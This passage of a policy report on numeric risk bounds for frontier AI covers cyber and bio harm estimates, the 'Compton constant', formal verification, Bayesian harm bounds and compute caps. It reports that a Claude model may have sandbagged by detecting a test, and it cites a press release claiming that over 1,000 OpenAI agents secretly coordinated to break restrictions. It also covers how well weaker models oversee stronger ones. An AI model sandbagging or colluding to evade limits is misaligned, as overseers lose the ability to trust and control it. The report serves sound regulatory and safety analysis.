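The paper compares the total with a benchmark of $1 billion from SB 53, although the statute applies that figure to a single incident. To bring the total below the benchmark, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of what public access allows. In the paper's calculation, ordinary safety filters reduce the harm only to $39.3 billion. Restricting the model to vetted customers reduces it to $0.32 billion, while publishing the weights doubles the original total to $135.8 billion.

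Only two of the inputs have much outside evidence behind them. The $500 billion comes from a separate study that combined several sources, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The 60 percent comes from a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, in which the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts. The authors openly state that they chose the rest themselves, including the division of the $500 billion, the number of extra attempts, the other success rates and the effect of each kind of access.

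The one measured fact about the model has little effect on the estimate. If GPT-5.5 had failed all ten attempts, the estimate would still be $49.9 billion, because nearly three-quarters of the total comes from assumptions about phishing, fraud and other common crimes. The measurement is also imprecise, since two successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 3 to 56 percent. The paper also multiplies estimates for the separate steps of a network attack and gets a success rate of 8.4 percent, about a seventh of the 60 percent in the table, but does not resolve the conflict.

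The total could be too high, because it ignores the use of AI for defence. If defenders prevented three-quarters of the added harm from the less sophisticated crimes, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. It could also be too low, because the calculation applies the higher success rate only to new attacks. If existing ransomware gangs also used the model and succeeded 60 percent of the time, attacks on large companies would add $32 billion instead of $12 billion. The conclusion about public access is more robust than the total, because even a starting figure of $100 billion leaves $13.6 billion of added harm.

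The result could be useful under a ceiling on expected harm but would be nearly useless under a ceiling on the chance of one great disaster, because most of the $67.9 billion comes from large numbers of small crimes. The paper's own proposed threshold doesn't use the dollar figure either. It would require stronger safeguards once a model can complete the whole simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, using a fixed budget of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes). The fixed budget matters because models did up to 59 percent better with 100 million tokens than with 10 million, and their performance showed no sign of levelling off.

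### Why biology gets no number

The same formula applies in principle to biological weapons, with casualties in place of dollars. But analysts can check cybercrime estimates against breach reports and other records, while sophisticated biological attacks have almost no modern record. The number of attempts is close to zero, nobody has observed the success rate of the whole process, and the harm is hypothetical. Experts can still estimate probabilities, but they have no outcomes to check them against.

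*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* also finds no test that could serve the same purpose as the simulated network attack. Such a test would have to be hard enough to tell the best models apart, be independently validated and cover the whole process. Existing tests mostly measure knowledge, which matters most in the early stages. On one virology test, leading models score about 52 percent, while experts average 22 percent. The later stages depend more on materials and practical skill, and the hardest of them limits the overall chance of success. If planning succeeds 40 percent of the time and the remaining stages succeed one time in 1,000, the whole attempt succeeds one time in 2,500. A model that made planning certain to succeed would raise that only to one in 1,000.

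This is reassuring only while the practical barriers last. Biological design software and automated laboratories may be lowering them, and an attacker who can choose between several routes can avoid the hardest one. Anthropic's trials have not settled how fast this is happening. Participants scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 then seemed slightly less helpful. The samples were small, and the newer model may have detected that it was being tested and given less help than it could.

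The best public evidence on the practical side is a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026). The researchers registered their analysis plan before they knew who had used AI, and independent judges assessed the results. Help from mid-2025 models did not significantly change how many novices completed a core set of tasks. This is good evidence against a dramatic effect from those models, and a reason not to treat high scores on knowledge tests as proof of danger.

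The trial is much weaker evidence that the risk is below a low bound. If each group had about 76 people and AI doubled the true success rate from 5 to 10 percent, a trial of that size would miss the difference about four times in five. Even if none of the 76 people with AI had succeeded, the rule of three would put the upper bound on their success rate at 4 percent. The models in the trial are also more than a year old, and the trial did not measure how much newer models would help an expert.

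### Speed as a substitute for harm

The harmonisation proposal drops expected harm as the measure for AI systems that carry out AI research. Such systems could speed up progress until safeguards fell behind, and there is no precedent from which to estimate how often that leads to disaster. The proposal instead sets a threshold on speed, which a model crosses by making AI progress at least five times faster than the earlier trend for at least three months.

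They took this from the companies' own rules. OpenAI's framework refers to progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months, and Anthropic's to double the normal rate, which the authors read as lasting a year. Measured as extra progress, the two are the same:

(5 − 1) × 3 months = (2 − 1) × 12 months = 12 months

An index from the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks to measure AI progress. On Anthropic's version of the index, Opus 4.5 scored 145 in November 2025 and Mythos Preview scored 161 about four and a half months later. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year, 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16.4.

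An outsider can check this calculation in minutes, unlike the cyber estimate. But it doesn't yield a probability of harm, so a regulator could not compare it with a risk bound. It also lags, because the index measures gains the developer made before the new model was available to help. And faster progress might come from more chips or staff, although it could warrant caution whatever the cause.

### The Compton constant

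In May 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, called on AI companies to calculate the "Compton constant", the probability that humans lose control of an artificial superintelligence. According to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), he put the probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat at 90 percent. He hoped that similar results from several companies would create the political will for global safety rules.

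The name refers to Arthur Compton, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project. Before the first nuclear test, Trinity, in July 1945, scientists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The writer Pearl Buck interviewed Compton and reported in 1959 that he would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculation came out slightly lower. Later versions misstate the limit. The Guardian gives one in three million, about nine times too low. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), the paper in which Tegmark and three of his students define the constant, gives three in 100,000, ten times too high. The paper also calls the story apocryphal. If Buck's account is right, Compton used a risk bound in the modern sense, a limit that could have stopped the work.

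The 90 percent figure comes from the MIT paper's study of one method of control, nested scalable oversight, and is not a forecast for AI in general. In this method, a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises one that is stronger still. The researchers measured how well weaker models oversee stronger ones in four games and rated both sides in Elo points, as in chess, where a 400-point lead makes a player roughly a ten-to-one favourite. For a system 400 points above its first overseer, oversight succeeded about 52 percent of the time in a debating game, 13.5 percent in the social deception game Mafia, 10 percent in a search for hidden flaws in code and 9.4 percent in a war game.

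A failure rate of about 90 percent therefore matches the two hardest games. That rate applies only if somebody builds such a system and relies on this one method of control, and it depends on the size of the gap. The debating game would give 48 percent. The paper suggests using more realistic settings to estimate the real constant. It also notes that the constant covers a single attempt at oversight, so the risk builds up with repeated attempts, as a yearly risk does over time.

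Compton's colleagues could calculate whether burning air would produce energy faster than it lost it, and a 1946 report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller concluded that it would not. AI researchers have no comparable theory for predicting what a superintelligent system would do. A company could follow Tegmark's advice and publish a percentage, but the result would depend heavily on which game it chose.

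### Rough numbers or qualitative thresholds

At present, companies mostly set their limits in words. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve developers, and all twelve got less than 25 percent for how they define the risk they will tolerate. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, so two honest evaluators with the same test results could disagree about whether a model had crossed one.

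Jackson and colleagues argue that numbers would let regulators compare systems, judge whether a safeguard reduces risk enough and see which assumptions matter most. Even an unfinished risk model can help, because building one makes analysts write down how they think the harm would happen. In the cyber estimate, for example, anyone who doubts that public access would produce 10 percent more ransomware attacks can substitute another figure and see what changes, which they couldn't do if the risk were only rated "severe".

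Gunitsky's objection that such figures look more precise than they are also applies here. Ziosi and colleagues, in their review of open problems in risk management, warn that scores are particularly misleading when officials use them to compare different kinds of risk. Some harms, such as violations of human rights, are hard to express on any scale. Jackson and colleagues accept much of this. Extra detail can make a poorly informed estimate look more accurate, and nobody can check a model of catastrophe against events that have not happened. They suggest partial checks, such as comparing one step of the model with a randomised trial, or varying each input to see whether the conclusion survives.

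How good a risk estimate must be depends on its use. A company deciding which safeguards to spend money on needs only their ranking, and two risk models may rank the same safeguard first even when their estimates of yearly damage differ widely. Enforcing a ceiling is more demanding because it may require cautious assumptions and an upper bound on the risk.

By that standard, the cyber estimate is strong enough to justify refusing some applications but too weak to justify approving others. Across the whole range for current cybercrime, the harm from public access is at least thirteen times the $1 billion benchmark, which would give a regulator solid grounds to refuse it. Access for vetted customers appears to pass at $0.32 billion, but that figure depends on an assumption that vetting removes more than 99 percent of the exposure. If 2 percent remained, the harm would be about $1.4 billion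 and the model would fail. A regulator could partly test the assumption by sending impostors to apply for access. If the company refused all of about 300 such applications, the regulator could be 95 percent confident that it admits fewer than one in 100 impostors.

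## Mathematical proof that a system is safe

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets a stated requirement on every possible input, whereas testing only shows how it behaves on the inputs that somebody tried. Engineers already use it for small, critical programs. Some researchers want to extend it to advanced AI, so that a developer could submit a proof as evidence that its system stays below a risk bound.

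### A program that obeys a stop signal

Suppose an AI system runs a motor through a short program. The program stores a value called "halted", which starts as false, and repeats three steps many times a second:

1. Read the stop signal.
2. If the signal is on, set "halted" to true.
3. If "halted" is true, set the motor's power to zero. Otherwise, set the power to whatever the AI requests.

Once the program reads a stop signal, the power must go to zero in that cycle and stay there. Testing can't cover every case. If each request is a 32-bit number, ten cycles alone allow more than 10⁹⁹ sequences of requests and signals.

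A short proof covers them all. It uses the claim that from step 3 of any cycle onwards, "halted" is true if a stop signal has ever arrived. In the first cycle, step 2 makes the claim true. If the claim holds in one cycle, it also holds in the next, because a new signal makes "halted" true and no step ever sets it back to false. The claim holds in every cycle, so once a stop signal has arrived, step 3 keeps the power at zero. The proof works for any request, so it applies even if the AI is an enormous neural network that nobody understands.

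But the proof assumes that the button's wire carries the signal, that the program keeps running and that the memory keeps "halted" true. The last assumption can fail. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro explains in his 2025 essay *Regulating AGI* that in a Row Hammer attack, certain patterns of memory access flip stored bits. Outside the computer, a vehicle on a hill may keep rolling after its motor loses power. The requirement may also be incomplete, since a program that never started the motor would satisfy it.

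Engineers have verified much larger programs. The original 2009 proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, covered about 8,700 lines of code and took roughly 20 person-years. HACMS, an American military research programme, tested verified components, including seL4, on real systems such as a crewed helicopter. The components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, according to *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's 2026 plan for a British research programme.

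### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a plan for applying this kind of reasoning to AI. Its 17 authors, who include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, argue that developers of sufficiently dangerous systems should have to provide quantitative safety guarantees, and that tests alone can't supply them. They cite civil engineering as a precedent, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and the failure rate fell below 0.4 percent per decade once engineers had better theory.

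A guaranteed safe AI system has three components besides the AI itself. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. For a self-driving car, it would include the brakes, the sensors, the weather and the ways other road users might move. The safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, for example with a ranked set of rules that puts avoiding people above staying in lane. The verifier proves that the car meets the specification, or bounds the probability that it fails to, assuming the world model is right. On the road, monitors would check whether the model's assumptions still hold. If an assumption fails, the car would switch to a backup system that has to meet only a smaller set of core rules.

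The paper grades each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Black-box simulator learned from data | The intuitions of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | Natural language, with a black-box AI to interpret it | Standard set of tests |
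| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for a few simple properties | Tests with randomised details |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physical law | Formal logic, with neural networks to recognise some concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failure |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written parts that humans have audited | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
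| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything humans might want, in all contexts | The same sampling, aimed first at likely failures |
| 8 | | | Sampling with a known degree of coverage after a finite time |
| 9 | | | Proven upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

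Companies mostly test frontier models with methods from the first few verifier levels, while Dalrymple and colleagues want level 8 or above for a strong guarantee. People don't have to read a formal proof to trust it, because a small program can check it. Omohundro cites a checker with only 708 lines of code. But a high level for one component can't make up for a low level for another. For example, a level 9 proof about a level 1 world model shows only that the car is safe inside a simulator nobody understands.

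### From a proof to a risk bound

A proof about a model becomes a probability about the real world once someone estimates how often the model is wrong. Suppose a system provably meets its specification for n steps in the world model, and the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. The probability that the system meets the specification in reality is then at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

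A controller that makes one decision an hour takes 8,760 steps a year. If its world model is wrong once in a million steps, the yearly chance of failure could be as high as 0.9 percent, even if the proof is correct. To guarantee a yearly chance below one in a million, the model could be wrong only about once in 9 billion steps. By the rule of three, testing alone would need about three million years of correct predictions to show this. A proof therefore avoids the limits of testing only if engineers have other grounds for trusting the world model. They might rely on well-established physics, or make the model so pessimistic that its errors are on the safe side.

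If a law set a risk bound, the regulator could write it into the specification. The developer would submit its world model and proof, and the regulator would run the proof checker. Experts would then audit the world model and estimate how much its errors could raise the risk. The proof would become one part of a safety case, and any remaining dispute would be about the proof's assumptions.

The regulator would also have to confirm that the proof applies to the system in use, since a developer could otherwise verify one version and deploy another. Ammann lists this as an open problem, along with how to let outsiders check a proof without exposing sensitive information. Omohundro suggests addressing the second problem with zero-knowledge proofs, cryptographic methods that let someone verify a claim without seeing the secrets behind it.

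### Acting on the worst plausible theory

A proof about one world model is little help if experts disagree about which model is right. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) shows how to bound the risk without choosing one. A vote among the models could reject the correct one, so the method uses the highest estimate of harm from any of them. As long as one of the models is right, the true risk can't be higher than that estimate.

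One absurd theory could then block everything, so the method first drops theories that the data have made implausible. Each theory starts with a prior weight, its probability before any data, and Bayes' rule updates the weights as data D arrive. With the theories ranked from most to least probable, the method keeps the nth theory if

P(n | D) ≥ α × [P(1 | D) + … + P(n | D)]

where α is a cut-off between 0 and 1. The bound on harm is then

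P(harm | action, true theory) ≤ max P(harm | action, theory i)

where the maximum covers every theory i that the method has kept. If the maximum exceeds the legal limit, the system refuses the action.

For example, suppose an AI agent proposes to install new software on a power grid, the harm is a national blackout, and the limit on its probability is 1 percent. Three theories of how the grid works started with equal weights, which are now as follows.

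| Theory | Weight after the data | Chance of a blackout |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1 in 1 million |
| B | 8% | 1 in 10,000 |
| C | 2% | 1 in 5 |

The weighted average is about 0.4 percent, so a system that used the average would go ahead with the installation. With α at 1 percent, the method keeps theory C, because its weight of 2 percent is more than 1 percent of the total, so the bound is 20 percent and the system refuses. With α at 5 percent, the method excludes theory C, the bound falls to 1 in 10,000 and the system goes ahead.

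The choice of the cut-off α depends on how sure the regulator wants to be that the true theory is still on the list. The true theory's weight can fall by bad luck, but the chance that it ever falls below a twentieth of its starting value is at most 1 in 20. If the true theory started at one third, there is at least a 95 percent chance that its weight never falls below 1.67 percent, so that a cut-off of 1 percent would keep it on the list. A cut-off of 5 percent would support less than 85 percent confidence.

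This guarantee requires more caution as the list of theories grows. With a million equally weighted theories, 95 percent confidence would require α to be below 1 in 20 million, so the method would keep some very unlikely theories and probably refuse many actions. The guarantee fails altogether if the true theory is not on the list.

Bengio and colleagues saw the over-caution in an experiment. A simulated agent chose among ten slot machines for up to 25 turns, and a payout above a certain size caused an explosion that ended the game. Across 10,000 games, a low α made the system refuse almost every action, which prevented explosions but earned the agent little. When α was close to 1, the system refused few actions and the agent often set off an explosion. At values in between, the method did about as well as simple averaging.

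### Provable contracts

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose building the checking into computers and machines. Their basic element is proof-carrying code, software that comes with a proof that it meets its specification. They want a global standard for hardware that runs only such code and comes with a proof that it meets its own specification.

A provable contract applies the same rule to actions. Suppose an AI tries to change a water plant's control program, and the contract sets a maximum chlorine level. The AI submits the new program with a proof that the level stays within the limit for every sensor reading in an agreed model of the plant. A small checker on secure hardware examines the proof, and the plant runs the new program only if the proof is valid. A "meta-contract" would control who may alter the rules, for instance by requiring a vote.

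An AI that can't find a proof can't act, so missing evidence counts against the action, as it does under affirmative safety. Omohundro prefers requiring proof to relying on liability because a powerful AI might conceal where it came from, leaving victims with nobody to sue. He also thinks people are too slow, and too easy to manipulate or bribe, to approve an advanced AI's actions one at a time, so they would write the rules in advance.

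The scheme protects only the machines that use it. Omohundro accepts that people with ordinary computers could still run any model they liked, so he proposes controlling what AI can reach, such as drones, robots and online services. Tegmark and Omohundro call provable safety the only path that guarantees controlled artificial general intelligence. Even if they are right, the guarantee would require replacing or isolating a large share of the world's hardware, and a government would have to decide what to allow in the meantime.

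### What the programmes have produced

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed its Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million. The programme started in 2024 under David Dalrymple, lead author of the guaranteed safe AI paper. He wanted to show that frontier AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a verified "gatekeeper".

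ARIA has since given up much of that plan. In November 2025 it cancelled an £18 million effort to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple said in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he now expected general models to acquire many of the abilities it needed anyway. The agency later dropped a planned funding round for uses such as energy and supply chains, though existing projects continued. In May 2026 Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple as director, wrote that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme would instead try to make society more resilient.

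ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme now concentrates on open-source tools for AI-assisted proof and on cybersecurity. Its web page describes eight new projects, sharing £22 million, that test whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware. Their targets include software that contains AI agents and code on millions of Android devices. If the projects succeed, frontier models will be harder to misuse against these systems and harder to release by accident. But the projects won't produce a bound on the risk from any frontier model.

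LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio launched in Montreal in June 2025, has stayed closer to the original aim. It started with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026), and in September 2026 it announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany (LawZero, 2026). It is developing "Scientist AI", a system that estimates probabilities without pursuing goals. One intended use is to block another AI's actions if they look too dangerous, much like the refusal rule in Bengio's 2024 paper.

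The theory behind it appeared in July 2026. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, would train the predictor to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true". It could then explain human writing without imitating the people who wrote it. Training would also never reward a prediction for its effects on the world, so the predictor would have no incentive to manipulate anyone. The paper proves that, under its assumptions,

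P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training error, and C is the most that training could multiply that share by. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

These numbers are illustrative, and a regulator would need real ones. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated false answers, and that C is small because training does not encourage such answers. These reasons are plausible but don't yet yield values to compare with a legal limit. The design is also incomplete, because the paper lists requirements for the step that separates claims from facts but gives no finished algorithm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026)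 calls the result "not an absolute guarantee". The result does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or more capable agents built on top of the predictor.

### Whether anyone can model the world and define harm

The most serious objection to guaranteed safe AI is that nobody has an adequate mathematical model of the physical and social world. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can represent its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, which a formal model at least makes explicit. They add that an AI could carry out a complicated plan to seize control only if the world were predictable enough for such planning, in which case accurate models must be possible.

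That last argument proves less than they need. An AI trying to cause harm needs to understand only one route that works, while a safety proof has to cover every route. People may also be unable to audit the model inside a powerful AI. The paper concedes that a highly accurate model of human behaviour would amount to artificial general intelligence.

A better reply is to avoid predicting people at all, and to let the world model include everything they might do. Suppose barriers keep pedestrians off the next 20 metres of road, and the model allows anyone to step out at any moment beyond that. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared can always stop in time if its speed v satisfies

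0.5v + v²/14 ≤ 20

which gives a limit of about 49 km/h. The proof needs no psychology. For a chatbot, the same approach fails, because a model that allowed users to do anything with its advice would include some who used harmless chemistry to poison a neighbour. Either the proof fails, or the model has to exclude such people and depends on predicting them again.

A related objection is that nobody can write a formal definition of harm. If engineers substitute something easier to measure, a capable AI may satisfy the measure and still cause the harm. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that many useful requirements are narrow enough to write down now, such as requiring that a DNA synthesiser be provably unable to make certain listed pathogens. AI could also help by finding cases in which two proposed definitions give different answers. In a 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues propose treating different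 readings of "harm" as rival theories and acting on the most worrying plausible one.

Defining the harm may be the easier part of a risk bound, since a statute can specify 100 deaths and a court can count them. The verifier has to connect those deaths to text that a model wrote months earlier, so much of the difficulty still lies in the world model. Data about harm can also mislead, because the theories "harm occurred" and "the sensors recorded harm" make identical predictions until someone tampers with the sensors. Bengio and colleagues suggest keeping both theories under consideration and counting tampering as a harm, so that the system could try to avoid even the first attempt at tampering.

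### What cheaper proofs change

Critics also say that neural networks are too large to verify. In one simple type of network, each unit is either on or off for a given input, so a thousand units allow up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰¹. Frontier models have far more units. Ammann accepts that a direct proof about a neural network controlling a power grid may not be feasible.

There are several ways around this. Engineers can leave the network unverified and check its actions, as in the stop program. They can also have AI translate what the network has learned into ordinary code that is easier to verify, as Tegmark and Omohundro propose. A third method uses a certificate, a mathematical function whose existence implies that the system is safe. For the power grid, it might be a function B of the grid's state that is negative at the start, is positive in every unsafe state and can never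 rise from negative to positive. The grid then can't become unsafe. AI can do the hard part, finding B, and a much simpler program can check it.

AI has changed the argument most by reducing the labour that proofs require. Proofs used to take so much skilled labour that few people attempted them for anything larger than seL4. AI systems now produce long computer-checked proofs, and nobody has to trust the AI that wrote one, since a false proof fails the check. ARIA's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* announced that the agency's new cybersecurity projects would work in eight-week sprints. The objection that verification is too expensive for important software is therefore much weaker, and it should weaken further for small neural controllers.

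Before anyone can prove that a frontier model is safe, someone must write a precise statement that it won't cause a catastrophe, and a world model in which that statement can be true or false. Faster proof-writing reduces the labour but provides neither. It also makes it more important to get both right, because an AI can prove the wrong statement as efficiently as the right one. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as proofs multiply, and wants tools that help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples.

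A legislature could still require proofs for parts of a frontier developer's operation whose requirements are easy to state. Two good candidates are the software that isolates a training run from the internet and the software that passes on an order to halt. OpenAI already relies on both, and a proof could cover attacks that its testers never tried. But for now, a law that required a proven bound on a frontier model's total risk of catastrophe would in effect ban the model.

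## Caps on computing power

A compute cap is a legal maximum on the computing power used to train or run a model. A legislature can set one even if nobody can yet show that a highly capable model is safe. To enforce it, officials have to count operations, but they don't have to judge a safety case or a proof. Because developers can estimate training compute in advance, officials can also refuse a model before it is trained.

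Compute is one of the few ingredients of AI that a government can physically control. Anyone can copy software for free and send it abroad in seconds, but frontier training needs expensive chips that depend on very few suppliers. Aguirre lists these bottlenecks in the chapter *How to not build AGI* of *Keep the Future Human*. One firm, ASML, makes the machines that etch the chips, TSMC manufactures the vast majority of them, and a few companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Google design them.

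*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft of a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, with principles borrowed from the treaties on nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons.

### Counting all the compute behind an answer

Developers usually report only the compute used to train the model itself, but Aguirre's rule in *Appendixes* counts much more. It starts from a model's output and works backwards through the "compute causal graph", his term for every computation that could have changed it. The count includes the compute used to run the model, train it, fine-tune it and prepare its data. If another AI model wrote some of the data, that model's training counts too, and so on back through earlier models. The tracing stops wherever a human significantly changed the input. Trial models that people chose to discard do not count.

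This rule matters most for distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Suppose the teacher took 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and the student's own training takes 10²⁵. The usual method counts only the 10²⁵ for the student, one-eightieth of the teacher's figure, although the student has acquired much of the teacher's ability. Aguirre's total for the student is 8.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the student's own training took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, its total would be 1.1 × 10²⁷, which is above his proposed cap of 10²⁷ even though neither training run exceeded the cap alone.

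A chip can record how many operations it performed but not who wrote the training data. A company that trains on web pages will take in text from other companies' models, and it can't tell how heavily a person edited each page. A rival that secretly distils a model by sending it millions of questions would report only its own compute. Inspectors would therefore need records of where the data came from as well as how much compute was used.

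### What Aguirre's caps allow

Aguirre proposes a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP in total and a speed limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second on running a model, which is roughly what 100,000 H100 chips can do at full speed. A system at the speed limit would use up the total in

10²⁷ FLOP ÷ 10²⁰ FLOP per second = 10⁷ seconds ≈ 116 days

The main text of the essay applies the 10²⁷ limit to all the compute behind any output, including the compute used to run the model. An agent working continuously on one problem at top speed would therefore have to stop after at most 116 days, or after 58 if its training had already used half the allowance. The tier table in *Appendixes* applies the limit to training alone, which would let the agent run indefinitely.

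The speed limit, which is meant to cover models that gain ability by reasoning for longer, is generous. Running a model takes about two operations per token for each active parameter (an adjustable value the model uses for that token), so a model with 500 billion active parameters needs about 10¹² FLOP per token. At the speed limit it could produce 100 million tokens a second, enough for a million agents writing 100 tokens a second each. Aguirre accepts that caps are unlikely to prevent AGI capable of serious disruption unless set quite low. He intends his caps to stop a runaway to superintelligence, and relies on liability and safety cases for less capable systems.

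His definition also affects what counts as one system. A thousand agents that exchange messages influence one another's outputs, so their compute is added together, while two customers' conversations with a chatbot are counted separately because neither influences the other. A developer might not know whether its agents are communicating. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a September 2026 press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents found a way to message each other and coordinated to break the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

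When Aguirre published his essay in March 2025, every model yet trained had used less compute than the cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, but it is unclear whether that is still true. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, published in December 2026, associates leading frontier models with roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, without naming any. The table compares that figure with estimates for earlier models, including Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4 and Grok 4.

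| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of Aguirre's cap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ | 0.03% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 4 × 10²⁴ | 0.4% |
| gpt-oss-120B (2025) | 5 × 10²⁴ | 0.5% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2% |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 50% |
| Leading models, late 2026 | about 10²⁷ | about 100% |

If a government adopted the cap now, the legality of the leading models would depend on disputes about how to count computation. For example, a developer's newest model, if trained partly on text from its previous one, could exceed the cap by Aguirre's count but not by the usual one.

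### From a national pause to an international agency

In Aguirre's example of how to introduce the caps, the American president's administration would first ask companies, on grounds of national security, to stop new training runs that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP. The request would cover every company that is based in the United States, does business there or uses chips made there. The administration would press other countries to do the same, and could lift the pause if they refused.

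Within about a year, companies would have to register training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP with a federal agency. Chip makers would have to build in controls so that any tightly connected cluster capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP per second (about 1,000 H100s) would need regular remote permission to keep computing. The United States, China and other countries that host advanced chip manufacturing would then negotiate an agreement and set up an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Members would restrict chip exports to countries that stayed out. In the last stage, the hardware would report its use directly to the international agency, and the limits agreed between the agency and its members would be legally binding in each country.

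The opening request is the weakest step, because a company could decline it. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* describes the Defense Production Act and the export control rules as promising ways to achieve some goals of a licensing regime without Congress, but concludes that a robust regime would almost certainly need new legislation. The wording about chips also leaves a gap, because TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. A rule about chips manufactured in the United States would miss those unless the company was already covered in another way.

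The agency could lower the cap to compensate for better algorithms. It could also raise the cap if that were "safe and advisable", and Aguirre suggests judging this by a standard such as provable safety guarantees. Nobody can yet give such guarantees for a frontier model, so for the foreseeable future the cap could only stay the same or fall.

### A limit a thousand times lower

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California non-profit that considers catastrophe the most likely result of building superintelligence with present methods, wants a far lower cap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for those between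 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and leave smaller runs unrestricted.

This treaty would have banned the training of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B and required approval for GPT-3. Because people could keep using existing models, a developer could exploit a loophole by taking one trained with far more than 10²⁴ FLOP and teaching it to reason better. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lists a separate ban on using more than 10²³ FLOP for post-training, the later phase in which developers refine a model.

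Scher and colleagues chose such low thresholds because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they think setting them too high would be much worse than setting them too low. They also expect that by the time a treaty took effect, better algorithms would allow a run of 10²⁴ FLOP to produce a more capable model.

Governments would have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or their equivalent in other chips, into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to one at a well-funded university laboratory. At 40 percent of full speed, 16 H100s perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, enough to complete a run of 10²² FLOP in 18 days, but a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take five years. The hardware limit thus makes the ban on large runs enforceable even where no inspector is present, though a cheater could go faster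 by linking several hidden clusters.

Anyone planning a training run above 10²² FLOP would send its code, data and estimated compute to a new technical body, and American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run on site. The body could pause the run if it found the results alarming. It could also authorise some specialised training, such as for medical uses.

ControlAI, a campaign group that Miotti leads, relies more on licences. In *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, it proposes one licence for training a model above 10²⁵ FLOP, one for data centres that run faster than 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, and one for building applications on a licensed model. The training licence would require detailed plans to reduce risk, including how to shut the system down. Data centres would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are. An application that added no significant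 capability would get automatic approval.

The compute thresholds in this scheme only trigger a licensing requirement, so a licensed developer could train a model of any size. The absolute limits on what a system can do apply even below those thresholds. ControlAI would prohibit systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks, escape their designated environment, improve other AI systems, or lack a safety case. The ban on AI that improves AI would sharply change current practice, because developers already use their models to write code for the next ones.

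| | Aguirre | Scher and colleagues | ControlAI |
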